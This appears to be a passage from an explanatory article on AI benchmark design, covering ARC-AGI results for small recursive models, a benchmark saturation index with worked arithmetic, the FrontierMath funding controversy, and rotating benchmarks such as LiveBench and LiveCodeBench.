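### The Tiny Recursive Model

A few months later, Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau kept HRM's loop but removed its hierarchy. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It repeatedly updates a working memory and then its current answer. TRM scored 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 40% on the semi-private ones, beating HRM on both with about a quarter of the parameters. This is further evidence that HRM didn't need two modules. The TRM paper, *Less is More*, won ARC Prize's first-place paper award for 2025.

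*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that recursion was the main reason for TRM's performance. It found that the version of TRM that ARC Prize had verified reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. This agrees with the HRM finding that refinement helps more in training than at test time. Replacing the task's ID with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero, so TRM also depends on having trained on each task's examples.

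Voting also raised TRM's score. The full procedure makes 1,000 predictions from altered versions of a task, reverses the alterations and takes the most common answers. It scored 10.75 points higher than a single prediction. ARC Prize had found that voting contributed little to HRM, but it compared larger and smaller pools of votes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an even simpler model, a small transformer trained from scratch on the public training tasks and the examples of the evaluation tasks, with a learned label for each task. It took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks, about the same as TRM. There is no hidden-test score to check this result against, so it is less certain than TRM's. Still, three quite different architectures reached 41% to 45% with the same kind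 of training, which suggests that the training contributed more to the scores than any of the architectures did.

### Does secrecy keep a benchmark useful?

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to over 90% in a year despite its private set. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., ICML 2026) measured how well each of 60 text benchmarks still separated its top five models. The results suggest that hidden tests offer no general protection against saturation.

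Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the uncertainty of that gap. For a test with *n* questions,

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%. Then

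SE = √((0.0736 + 0.1056) / 20) ≈ 0.095

*R* = 0.04 / 0.095 ≈ 0.42, and index = exp(−0.18) ≈ 0.84

Akhtar and colleagues count values of 0.7 or more as high saturation and values of 0.9 or more as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The standard formula for the error divides by *n* instead of its square root. They used the square root to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. The choice greatly affects individual values. With the standard formula, the index in the example would be 0.03, which they would class as low. When they tried the standard formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is finished.

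The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the maximum. Five models that all score 30% would give an index of 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation, because a new kind of model might later separate from the others, but their formula can't distinguish stagnation from saturation.

### What predicted saturation

When Akhtar and colleagues analyzed the possible factors together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones were less so. Neither public access to the test data nor the answer format had a reliable effect. The age effect looks modest in the raw figures. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant.

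The formula produces part of the effect of test size. If the test in the example had 10,000 questions and the same two scores, the index would fall from 0.84 to 0.41. A larger test separates models more reliably, which is a real advantage. But the drop in the index follows from the arithmetic of sampling and doesn't show that models take longer to master larger tests.

The evidence about secrecy is much thinner, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If someone picked four of the 60 at random, the chance that none would be among the 29 highly saturated ones is

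(31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ≈ 6.5%.

Even if all four private benchmarks had escaped high saturation, a simple comparison of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values, which can reveal somewhat more, but four cases are still very few. They say their results reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. A safer conclusion is that they found no sign of a difference and could easily have missed one.

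Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. The ARC-AGI-2 competition shows that a test can approach saturation without a leak, because systems learn to do the task. GPQA was contaminated but not saturated in the comparison that included Soofi S, the German–English model that had trained on reworded GPQA questions. Its score was inflated, but the models' scores ranged from 34% to 50%, so the test still appeared to separate them well. A hidden set is meant to keep leaks from inflating scores, but systems can still reach 100% on it by learning the task.

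Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and gave ARC-AGI as an example of one that had lasted. The December 2026 results made that example out of date, at least for ARC-AGI-2.

### FrontierMath and the funder's access

A hidden test requires people to trust whoever keeps it, and this became an issue with FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs its own evaluations, released the benchmark in November 2024. It consists of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI kept almost all of them private to prevent contamination. The best models initially solved less than 2%. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

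Epoch AI first named OpenAI as a funder in a revision of the FrontierMath paper published on the day of that announcement. In January 2025, after a contributor complained that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

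No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken this agreement. But OpenAI, whose score attracted the most attention, could also have used the problems to choose between versions of a model. Its competitors couldn't, because the problems were hidden from them and from the public.

Epoch AI called its lack of transparency a mistake and promised to tell contributors at the outset about funding and access to their work. It published the terms of OpenAI's access and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much lower score on these problems than on the rest would suggest that access had helped. But for a model that solves 25% of the problems, the difference between its scores on 50 problems and on 250 others has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so access would have to add about 13 points for the difference to reach two standard errors.

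In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%. OpenAI had used more computation, a different version of the model and possibly a different selection of problems for its earlier score, so the difference doesn't show that the score was dishonest. But outsiders couldn't separate these causes by running the problems themselves, as Hugging Face's users had done when they disputed the MMLU scores.

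ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI labs. Its policy is to name all donors, give none of them privileged access to the hidden tasks, and publish results on a fixed schedule. An independent academic panel reviews the methods, though not each result. These rules address the problem of a funder with special access, but they can't replace inspection by outsiders who want to find faults. Outsiders can inspect SWE-bench Pro's public tasks in this way, but not its held-out split.

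### Replacing the questions

A benchmark's questions don't need to stay secret for long if its organizers keep writing new ones. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both from 2024, were early examples of this approach. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates or rotating hidden subsets, along with rules for when to revise or retire a test.

LiveBench takes material from sources such as recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and scores answers without a human or AI judge. Its designers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, which would renew the whole test in six months. Under that schedule, a model tested six months after its training data ends would face only questions written since then. After three months, half of the questions could already be in its training data. In practice the updates have come less often. The organizers also keep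 the newest questions secret for a short time before publishing them.

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one was published. Testers can then score a model on only the problems published after its training data ends, without deleting the older ones. LiveCodeBench reports that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones. This suggests contamination, unless the later problems were harder, as the new ImageNet images were.

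Replacing questions, rather than keeping one set permanently hidden, lets outsiders eventually examine every question and report errors. It also limits how long anyone can tune to the same items. But scores from different months aren't directly comparable unless the organizers rerun older models on the new questions, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn a model. Organizers who take questions from contests also can't control how difficult the next batch will be.

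New questions of the same type don't prevent saturation either. Once a model can solve nearly every contest problem, next month's contest won't distinguish it from competing models. ARC Prize changes the task as well as the questions in its new versions, so ARC-AGI-3 has games instead of grids. This makes the new version harder for current models, but its scores can't be compared with the old version's to measure progress.
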